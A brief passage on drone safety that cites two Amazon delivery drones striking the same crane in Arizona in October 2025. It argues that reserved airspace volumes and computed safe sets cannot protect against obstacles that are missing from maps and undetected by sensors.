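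Drones can also hit obstacles, as when two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025. Whatever caused those crashes, neither a reserved volume nor a computed safe set protects a drone from a crane that is missing from its map and undetected by its sensors.
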